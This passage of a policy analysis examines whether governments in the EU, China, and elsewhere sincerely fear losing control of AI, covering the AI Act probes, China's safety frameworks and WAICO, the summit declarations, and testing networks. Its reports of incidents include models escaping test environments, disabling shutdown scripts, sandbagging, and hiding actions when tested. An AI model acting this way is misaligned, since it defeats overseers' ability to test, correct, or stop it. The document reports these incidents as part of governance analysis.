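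Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the formal questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked in November for further information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which is central to the worry about control.

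Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. The decision could slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but a test meant to stay inside a closed environment does not fit that phrase well. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

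So the first big case depends on a gap that dates from the Act's origins as a product safety law. Such a law naturally applies once a product reaches customers, but a model that its developers cannot control may be dangerous before anyone has bought it. If the Commission fights for the wider reading in court, it will be making an effort, and losing American goodwill, over a danger that has little to do with market access. Its claims to fear loss of control will look weaker if it gives up at the first objection.

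Critics also doubt that the EU has the means to enforce its rules. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers complained that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

### Cost, timing and a leaked paper

The EU's model rules hurt it mainly by slowing its access to new models and causing friction with Washington. Foreign companies bear most of the compliance costs, so those costs are poor evidence of European sacrifice. Judged by what each has sacrificed, the EU's concern looks more sincere than that of Britain, which has avoided both slower access and friction with Washington, although the EU never had a leading position in AI to give up.

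The timing of the EU's push for a global AI pact gives some support to both interpretations. The Financial Times reported that Brussels renewed the push after the American midterms in November 2026, hoping that a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade. That looks like a response to opportunity. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen had already promised in October to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance, when the prospects were poor and the summer's incidents were fresh. Trump's weaker position therefore explains why Brussels renewed its efforts better than it explains why Brussels wants a pact.

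The leaked paper of November 2023 is the closest thing to a private record, and it shows three governments asking for weaker rules than they had seemed to favour at Bletchley. Nothing comparable has emerged from inside the Commission, whose archives normally open after 30 years. On the public evidence, the Commission and the Parliament would probably have regulated powerful models even if no other country had followed, because ChatGPT had exposed a gap in a law they were already writing. Their concern about catastrophe seems real, but preventing it was never the law's main purpose, and the national governments with AI companies to protect were the first to treat that aim as negotiable.

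## China: risk warnings, safety frameworks and a new world organisation

China has had binding rules for chatbots since August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. Companies must register their models and test them before offering them to the public. Most of these tests check for content the Communist Party dislikes. But Chinese officials have also warned, in stronger terms each year, that people could lose control of AI. They often use the same words for both concerns, which makes their motives harder to judge.

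### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears twice on the cover of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The official English text translates it as "security" in the committee's name and "safety" in the title.

In party usage, *anquan* also covers political security, meaning the protection of the party's rule. An *anquan* assessment of a chatbot may therefore check whether it helps people make nerve gas or whether it criticises President Xi Jinping. According to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), China's 2023 rules for generative AI are mostly about the second kind of test. In a technical standard written to go with the rules, TC260 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core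 socialist values", and tells developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions.

"Control" is nearly as ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist quoted in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that when Chinese officials call for "controllable" AI, they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is narrower, so it is a better guide to whether officials fear AI itself.

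### Official warnings since 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for AI to remain under human control and for tests matched to the level of risk. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain, a complaint about American chip controls. At Bletchley, China joined other countries in endorsing the warning of catastrophic harm, and its vice-minister insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI.

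At a meeting known as the Third Plenum in July 2024, the party's Central Committee adopted a decision that included a plan for an AI safety supervision system, alongside measures on pandemics and cybersecurity. Singer and colleagues report that the official explanation mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". It is therefore unclear whether the committee had catastrophe in mind. The decision is still better evidence than a summit speech, because it was mainly meant to tell domestic officials what to work on.

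TC260 published the first edition of its safety framework two months later, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 has updated the framework every September since.

| Edition | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and "preventing loss of control" becomes a governing principle |
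| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of improving itself, and models have broken out of test environments into real systems |

The wording of the first two editions comes from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It also reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained the 2025 principle as a guard against threats to human survival. TC260 itself goes further than the Bletchley declaration in the third edition, which lists "human survival and development" among the things AI could endanger and calls for common international norms on catastrophic risks.

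The third edition also describes specific incidents, without naming the models or their developers. Some models have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done when they recognised that they were being tested. TC260 warns that humans may become unable to predict and control AI's speed and direction. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Burnham a similar warning ten weeks later.

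But fear of AI does not explain every clause in the framework. It calls promoting innovation the "first priority". It also lists "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off chips and software among the safety risks of computing infrastructure. This is reasonable under the broad meaning of *anquan*, since a hospital that cannot replace its chips has a security problem, but it puts a trade dispute on the same list as models that escape from their tests.

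Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), says the framework is not mandatory but calls it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued separate guidelines for AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

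### What the scientists say

Chinese scientists have spoken about extinction much more bluntly than the state has. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", he said. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warns of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

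Such remarks are the views of individuals, though foreigners sometimes quote them as China's position. Still, the party influences what professors say in public, and Yao spoke at a conference that the government helps to run, which suggests that Chinese leaders do not mind the warnings. But a government gives up nothing by letting a famous scientist give one, and it makes China look responsible to foreign guests.

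However, scientists have influenced policy. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports, trace the concern to a few researchers in the late 2010s. International meetings and joint statements gave it more standing, and eventually the state backed an organisation to represent it. On this account, officials may have adopted the scientists' concern because it was useful, but they did not invent the danger as a diplomatic tool.

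### An institute without staff

That organisation is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its founders describe it as China's version of an AI safety institute. They include Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who has been the association's main public voice.

The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a "research network". "Network" is more accurate, because the association links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

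In its founding document, the association called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But its researchers noted in a follow-up article, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, that in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It did not test models itself. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, confirmed that the government backed the association.

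The institute cannot test models and has no website in Chinese, which suggests that it exists mainly to talk to foreigners. Singer and colleagues similarly conclude that the government probably supported it mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, though they think the experts who lead it are sincerely worried. They also offer a less cynical reason for its loose structure. Several institutions in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become China's safety institute, and creating a network meant the government did not have to choose one of them.

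The association has since lost prominence to a newer body. In July 2026 Xi listed China's contributions to global AI governance and left the association out. The third edition of the framework instead names the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded that month, as a platform for cooperation on safety.

### Company promises and laboratory tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments much like those developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. The following July, the companies other than DeepSeek repeated the commitments under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere had a mixed record. The Chinese government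 could have made the commitments compulsory, as it did with content tests and labels for AI-generated material.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. The two also tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, deception and self-copying. They sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and put no model in red. Most models reached yellow for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and the testers could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks.

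This passes the hoop test for sincerity, since somebody close to the Chinese government is studying the dangers that officials describe. The laboratory also used Inspect, testing software written by Britain's AI Security Institute. This is only weak evidence of good faith, because Inspect is free and the laboratory, not a ministry, chose it.

Safety incidents have also involved China's own models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment run by the British institute, The Straits Times reports. Moonshot had released the model a month earlier, during the World AI Conference. The third edition of the framework followed within weeks of the incident, but TC260 publishes one every September, so the timing is little evidence of official concern. It would be stronger evidence if regulators now made Moonshot change something.

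### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai with the UN Secretary-General present, and Xi announced it to the World AI Conference the next day. By November it had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* ("Foreign ministry: more countries are welcome to join"; Cao and Sun, 2026).

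SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. No EU or G7 country had joined, and neither had India. China is the only member with leading AI developers.

The agreement gives the organisation little power over AI developers. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source models, work with the UN and other organisations, and coordinate "governance rules and technical standards". The organisation covers only civilian AI, and none of its functions involves inspecting developers or testing their models.

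A council of all the members decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so with 38 members, a meeting of 26 could decide with 18 votes. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's legislature provided the first on 6 November. Companies may contribute money if the council approves, so Chinese developers could help fund the organisation.

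### A bid to write the rules

*China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Caixin Global, describes a Chinese ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. Officials have been fairly open about this. When China first proposed the organisation, vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

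The organisation's members could influence ISO standards by coordinating their votes, even if the organisation never publishes a standard itself. An ISO draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it, so a group that agrees its position in Shanghai could block a draft more easily than pass one. But many of the members do not take part in ISO's work on AI, and those that do have their own interests.

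Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst writing in DigiChina, calls the organisation a way of getting developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks Xi is betting on governments that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of joining institutions they did not design. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models. A country whose ministries already use Chinese models will find Chinese tests and technical formats the easiest to adopt.

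Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, and promised 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system. The training is cheap for China, at about a thousand places a year. Schaefer is not yet convinced the plan will work, because China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful.

China therefore has a strong strategic motive, but the organisation does not depend on warnings of catastrophe. Of its four stated purposes, three concern access, cooperation and development, and the fourth mentions risk only in general terms. Governments joined to get technology and training. If Beijing were using fear of extinction to gain control of standards, the body it created to coordinate them would probably emphasise that risk more.

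Xi combined safety and strategy in his speech, published as *Full text* (2026). He said that AI must always be under human control and called for measures to prevent a loss of control. Arcesati believes this was his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. Immediately after the sentence on human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing describes the American chip controls.

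China's science ministry called for AI to stay under human control in its 2021 ethical norms, a year before the first round of American controls. That the principle came before the grievance suggests it is more than a cover for it, although Xi now finds it convenient to mention both at once.

### Suspicion on both sides

On 14 September 2026 Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". The Global Times, a party newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal for slower development a "Cold War" tactic. The day before, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had written that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Also on 14 September, TC260 released the framework in which it warned that self-improving AI might escape human control.

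Beijing accepts that AI is dangerous but suspects Americans of using the danger to keep China behind, so these statements are less contradictory than they look. The Chinese current-affairs programme that interviewed Wen told viewers that an American technology executive was urging companies to slow down while also describing Chinese AI as a threat to US national security. Amodei's essay had made both points. A Chinese official could fear uncontrollable AI and still see that combination as an unfair offer.

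Some Americans have the opposite suspicion, that China talks about safety to slow the United States down or to get the chip controls lifted. The first motive does not fit the evidence well. A country using safety to hold back a leader should warn most when it is furthest behind. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes in DigiChina that Chinese decision makers gave model safety low priority when their models lagged, and have talked about it more as the models caught up. Beijing also had an easy chance to support a slowdown in September, when a leading American company proposed one, but the party's press attacked the proposal.

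The suspicion about chips is better supported, since chip controls appear alongside safety in both Xi's speech and the framework. It would be confirmed if Chinese negotiators offered safety measures in exchange for chips. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks the United States should walk away if chips are all they want, because nobody does difficult safety work well as a half-hearted concession.

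Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that China and the United States can reduce the danger without trusting each other. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own developers work more safely, whatever the other did, because an accident would harm its own country. He doubts that binding agreements are possible now and would treat one as a bonus.

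Talks would still let experts share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, as long as these methods improved safety much more than capability. Sheehan, for example, would want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Talks would also let each side judge how well the other understands a risk. American officials cannot simply trust that China is testing for a risk, but after a few hours of technical discussion they can usually tell whether anyone has thought seriously about it. Without such contact, each government will assume that the other is racing recklessly.

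Sheehan's approach largely avoids the question of sincerity, but a government will still act alone only if it believes an accident is likely enough to be worth preventing. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that fears catastrophe too little races even when its rival does not. Sheehan admits that his approach may prove insufficient. Its advantage is that it only requires a government to fear for its own country, which is easier to believe in than concern for humanity.

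### Political control and fear of AI

Sceptics, including the China Media Project, a research group that studies the party's language, emphasise the political side of *anquan*. They can point out that China's binding rules mostly protect the party's control of information. Sheehan describes the rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world. They began with information controls and now also cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. Safeguards for agents are still emerging.

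The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, sees promising signs in China, as does Concordia AI. The Shanghai tests and three increasingly specific frameworks support their view. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also reports growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a roadmap from China's most influential AI standards body. However, MIRI and Concordia both have a stake in the answer, because MIRI's proposed halt would fail without China and Concordia helped to write one of the frameworks.

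The sceptics are right about the present rules, but a government preoccupied with political control can still sincerely fear losing control of AI. A party that does not tolerate independent newspapers has strong reasons to fear software that ignores instructions and attacks government networks. Arcesati thinks the leadership's idea of human control may be broader than the Western one and include preserving human judgement and power in general. She doubts that the leadership is mainly worried about misaligned superintelligence.

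China's results on the six tests are uneven. It looks best on the own-firms test, because its binding rules apply first to Chinese companies, which must pass official tests before they can sell a chatbot at home. But these rules are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A developer can be refused permission because its chatbot discusses the 1989 Tiananmen protests, while the frameworks on self-copying and deception remain voluntary. The companies' record with voluntary commitments suggests that this is an important weakness.

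The association had no budget in 2025, and Xi's offers to developing countries cost China little and gain it influence. Restricting its open-source models could be a sacrifice, because they have won China users all over the world. TC260 acknowledges that people can strip out the models' safeguards and that nobody can then update every copy, and Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to some of them. Giving up that advantage because of what terrorists might build would suggest concern about AI. But Beijing might instead want to stop foreigners from learning Chinese techniques, which would not show any fear of AI, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which reason applied.

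China's warnings have persisted and grown more specific even as it has narrowed the gap with the United States. This suggests they are sincere, though the evidence is weaker because the same leader has been in power throughout. Lu explains the same pattern as strategy, arguing that a country that wants to lead the world in AI has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. Outsiders have almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders say in private. They usually see only summaries of what Xi tells the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and the party chooses what goes into them.

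Chinese leaders probably worry about losing control of AI, as one of many threats to order and to their own authority. So far they have expressed this worry in guidance and speeches, but have used their legal powers for other risks. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. Chinese regulators can already keep a chatbot off the market. If that law required them to block models that failed tests for deception or help with pathogens, Beijing would be restricting its own companies because of the risks described in its frameworks.

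## The later summits and the countries without leading AI companies

Most governments have no leading AI developer to protect or restrain. South Korea, France and then India hosted the summits after Bletchley. Each host had its own AI industry to promote, so the summit texts show how much of the original concern remained when another country was in charge.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Of the later summits, the one South Korea co-hosted with Britain in May 2024 stayed closest to Bletchley's focus on catastrophic risk. President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted his country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and that April he had announced about $7 billion for AI and AI chips. His officials added innovation and inclusion to the summit's agenda. Even so, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed the series' most specific text on catastrophe. Its two examples of severe risk were a model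 that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers also promised to work on shared thresholds beyond which such risks would be unacceptable, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the text.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they set themselves. Most of the large Western developers had published a framework by the following spring. Governments never produced the shared risk thresholds they had promised.

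France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that talks on security threats and company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for them. Delegates heard that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He also cites a Times report that Washington had insisted the statement not mention existential risk. The final text, in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, has one paragraph on safety. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". China and India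 were among about sixty signatories, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

For countries without large AI companies, the Paris summit did produce Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest that started with $400 million. In April 2026 Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) welcomed an agreement between Current AI and the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

India, the first host in the global South, went further in the same direction in February 2026. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" that had brought more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety" (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026)). It mentions "potential security aspects" and describes voluntary, industry-led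 measures as important. Its main promises, almost all explicitly voluntary, were a charter on spreading access to AI and shared collections of tools and successful uses. Officials from Singapore, Malaysia, the World Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, discussed how far safety measures lag behind the technology, but in a separate session (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)).

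The summit texts gained signatories as their warnings shrank. Twenty-seven countries signed the Seoul text, about 60 signed the Paris text, and 87 signed the Delhi text, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Signing also committed governments to less each time, so the longer lists are not evidence of wider concern.

### A network of institutes

Technical work lasted better than the declarations. In San Francisco in November 2024, ten members launched a network of AI safety institutes, building on a statement from the Seoul summit. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

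The members have run joint tests, mainly to learn whether different institutes can get comparable results from the same model. In the first test, British, American and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change its scores. Later rounds covered how well safeguards work in different languages, and whether AI agents leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

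In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain their coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, describe the change as part of a wider pattern, since the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The members have since met in Seoul and published a shared document on good practice in testing (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

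The network is an attempt to agree on testing methods outside ISO and IEC, and its members have been open about what they hope to gain. Greenberg reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, said that by uniting countries on evaluation "we’ll lead from the front, shape the future". Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* also notes that each country wants to shape international AI governance. Every national member of ISO has a vote on a final draft, but when the network was renamed, it had only one African member and none from Latin America. China and India were not members either, although India had announced its own safety institute.

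The network's documents are not binding, but a regulator in Jakarta who needs a test for dangerous capabilities and has no laboratory to devise one may well use the network's. The new name suits that role at least as well as the old one, because much of what standards bodies do is agree on how to measure things. The members' choice to drop talk of danger suggests that it was not the source of the network's influence. They seem to have decided that they could promote their tests just as well without it.

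### The objection from countries without frontier companies

Leaders and scholars elsewhere have complained about the priorities behind these efforts. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, who co-chaired the Paris summit, said there that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. In September 2024 President Lula of Brazil told the UN General Assembly that control of AI was becoming concentrated in a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI researcher who advised the UN, told its news service that year that the biggest threat to Africa was colonisation by foreign AI companies that left no room for local solutions.

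The first of the objection's three parts is that safety rules protect the leading companies. A hypothetical $5 million set of tests would add half a percent to a $1 billion training budget but 25 percent to a $20 million one. Compute thresholds address much of this concern, since developers with small budgets stay below them, but they address it less well for a company in Bangalore or São Paulo that hopes to catch up.

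Critics have a strong example in Biden's Diffusion Rule, which would have capped imports of advanced chips by India, Brazil and Kenya. Officials justified it partly by the danger of AI-assisted weapons. The rule never took full effect, but it showed how a rule about extreme risk could limit what poorer countries can build. Limits on releasing model weights would also hurt these countries, because many of their developers start from models that anyone can download.

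The third part of the argument is that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from jobs, discrimination and access. Brookings, a Washington think tank, made much the same point when it welcomed the change of focus at the Paris summit.

People who fear catastrophe can accept some of this. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, co-wrote a plan for medium-sized economies to build advanced AI together. Countries that could not do so would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

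The critics have interests too. India wanted investment from the companies whose dominance others complained about, and got it. A declaration that favoured voluntary industry measures also suited those companies better than the Seoul text had, so dropping extreme risk from the agenda did little to weaken them.

### The reply

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian diplomat who serves as the UN's technology envoy, gave the main reply in November 2026. He said companies may develop models in a couple of places, but "the risk can travel anywhere". High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Many governments cannot test the foreign models their banks and hospitals use, so they would gain more than most from competent outside checks.

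Some countries without leading AI companies have asked for control of frontier AI. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore, signed at first, as did the European Commission. Gill counted 32 countries two months later. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, evaluation by independent experts, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The United States, China, India and Brazil were not among the first signatories.

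Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the same point in commercial terms when she hosted a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. An interviewer asked whether a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She said yes to both, and said that being able to stop "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

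Barbados and Kenya have little prospect of writing the world's AI standards, so the suspicion that larger powers raise AI risk to shape those standards hardly applies to them. Their appeals still cost them little, because foreign companies would pay for most of the testing. Mottley said that participants in Bridgetown had urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. The appeals also came with requests for greater access to AI. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, and the summit's call to action asked for more investment in AI in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But these governments have at least shown that a country can worry about dangerous models while seeking access to AI.

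In 2023 Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules on foundation models, partly to protect the German company Aleph Alpha. In September 2026, however, Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a call for mandatory testing. The summer's incidents may have changed the government's view, but by then Germany also had a different chancellor, and Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build frontier models.

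### Can shared evidence settle the question of risk?

The International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025, was written in the hope that governments that disagree about the rules might still accept one account of the evidence. Nearly a hundred experts worked on it, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and by the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report recommends no policies. It records a disagreement among experts about loss of control, which some thought implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

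This made it harder to call the danger an American invention, but it did not make anyone act. Summit hosts could still ignore the evidence without disputing it. At the Paris summit two weeks later, organisers held the discussion of the report in what Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a back room. A second edition appeared shortly before the Delhi summit, whose declaration left out risk altogether.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two institutions with wider membership, a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Associated Press reported that in February 2026 members approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. In June the panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether people misused it or it acted alone (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).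 The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that 111 of the countries at the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

Science and rule-making are harder to separate in measurement. Guterres argued in Delhi that agreeing on how to test systems and measure risk creates "interoperability" (Open Magazine's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation*). He was right, but a panel that chooses how to measure a risk also partly chooses the standard. If it judged biological danger by the British institute's tests, regulators would have a reason to adopt those tests, and Britain would gain. The Tsinghua scholar in Inquirer fears a version of this, in which one country's definition of risk becomes the unquestioned "scientific consensus".

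A broad panel can reduce that problem by noticing what the leading laboratories overlook. In November the panel published a brief on testing AI in local languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. An English-only test could pass a model that gives dangerous answers in Hausa. Shared science can help establish whether a danger exists. It has largely done so for weapons and cyberattacks, but less so for extinction, because experts disagree about that risk.

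### Timing and persistence

The summit declarations do not show lasting concern about extreme risk. The subject almost vanished from them between May 2024 and February 2026, although AI became more capable and no new finding showed that the danger had shrunk. The hosts' hopes for investment and the change of government in Washington explain this better than the evidence about the risk does. The joint tests and scientific reports continued throughout, so some officials evidently still thought the subject mattered.

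The timing of the later revival fits sincere concern better. The Nordic appeal cites models that had bypassed testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that month, compared with three in 2017.

France is the most useful single case because Macron has been president throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain its shifts in position. His government signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, opposed binding rules days later, and gave risk only a minor place at its own summit in 2025. On 9 November 2026 he brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers and warned of "real risks to our collective security". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that six countries and ten companies signed the resulting declaration, which includes promises of shutdown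 mechanisms and outside testing. The declaration sets no shared risk limits, which ministers had promised in Seoul to work on. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

Two weeks later Macron proposed making access to markets conditional on accepting the declaration's principles, which would introduce a penalty for ignoring them. The condition would also suit France, because Mistral had signed at the start while Google, Meta and China had not. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed too, so it would not exclude all of Mistral's American rivals. Macron's new concern looks like a response to the summer's incidents, expressed through a proposal that would do little harm to French industry.

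Guterres wants governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, covering testing, transparency and independent oversight. Gill says it is "not a treaty" and not regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the framework's progress will depend on his successor and on governments that have not committed to it.

Switzerland will host the next summit in the original series, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), and its two priorities are using AI for progress and developing it responsibly. The Swiss government chose them in August 2026, before the Nordic appeal and the meetings in Paris and Bridgetown. The government still has time to put the missing thresholds from Seoul on the agenda.

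## The claim that AI companies shaped government concern

AI companies have taken part in most of the events described so far. Three of their chief executives discussed existential threats with Sunak months before Bletchley, and six companies signed Trump's accord. Many critics think governments got the idea of existential risk from the companies. If so, the strategy behind the warnings was commercial, but ministers could still be sincere, since people can honestly believe what a lobbyist tells them.

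### Two accusations that predict different laws

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a strong version of this claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies respond to evidence of harm by exaggerating future dangers, whereas tobacco companies asked for more research. The exaggeration makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and makes it seem that only the companies that build AI can control it. The evidence is mostly about timing. According to Kayser-Bril, American documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, von der Leyen read out the extinction statement, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies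 had helped to design.

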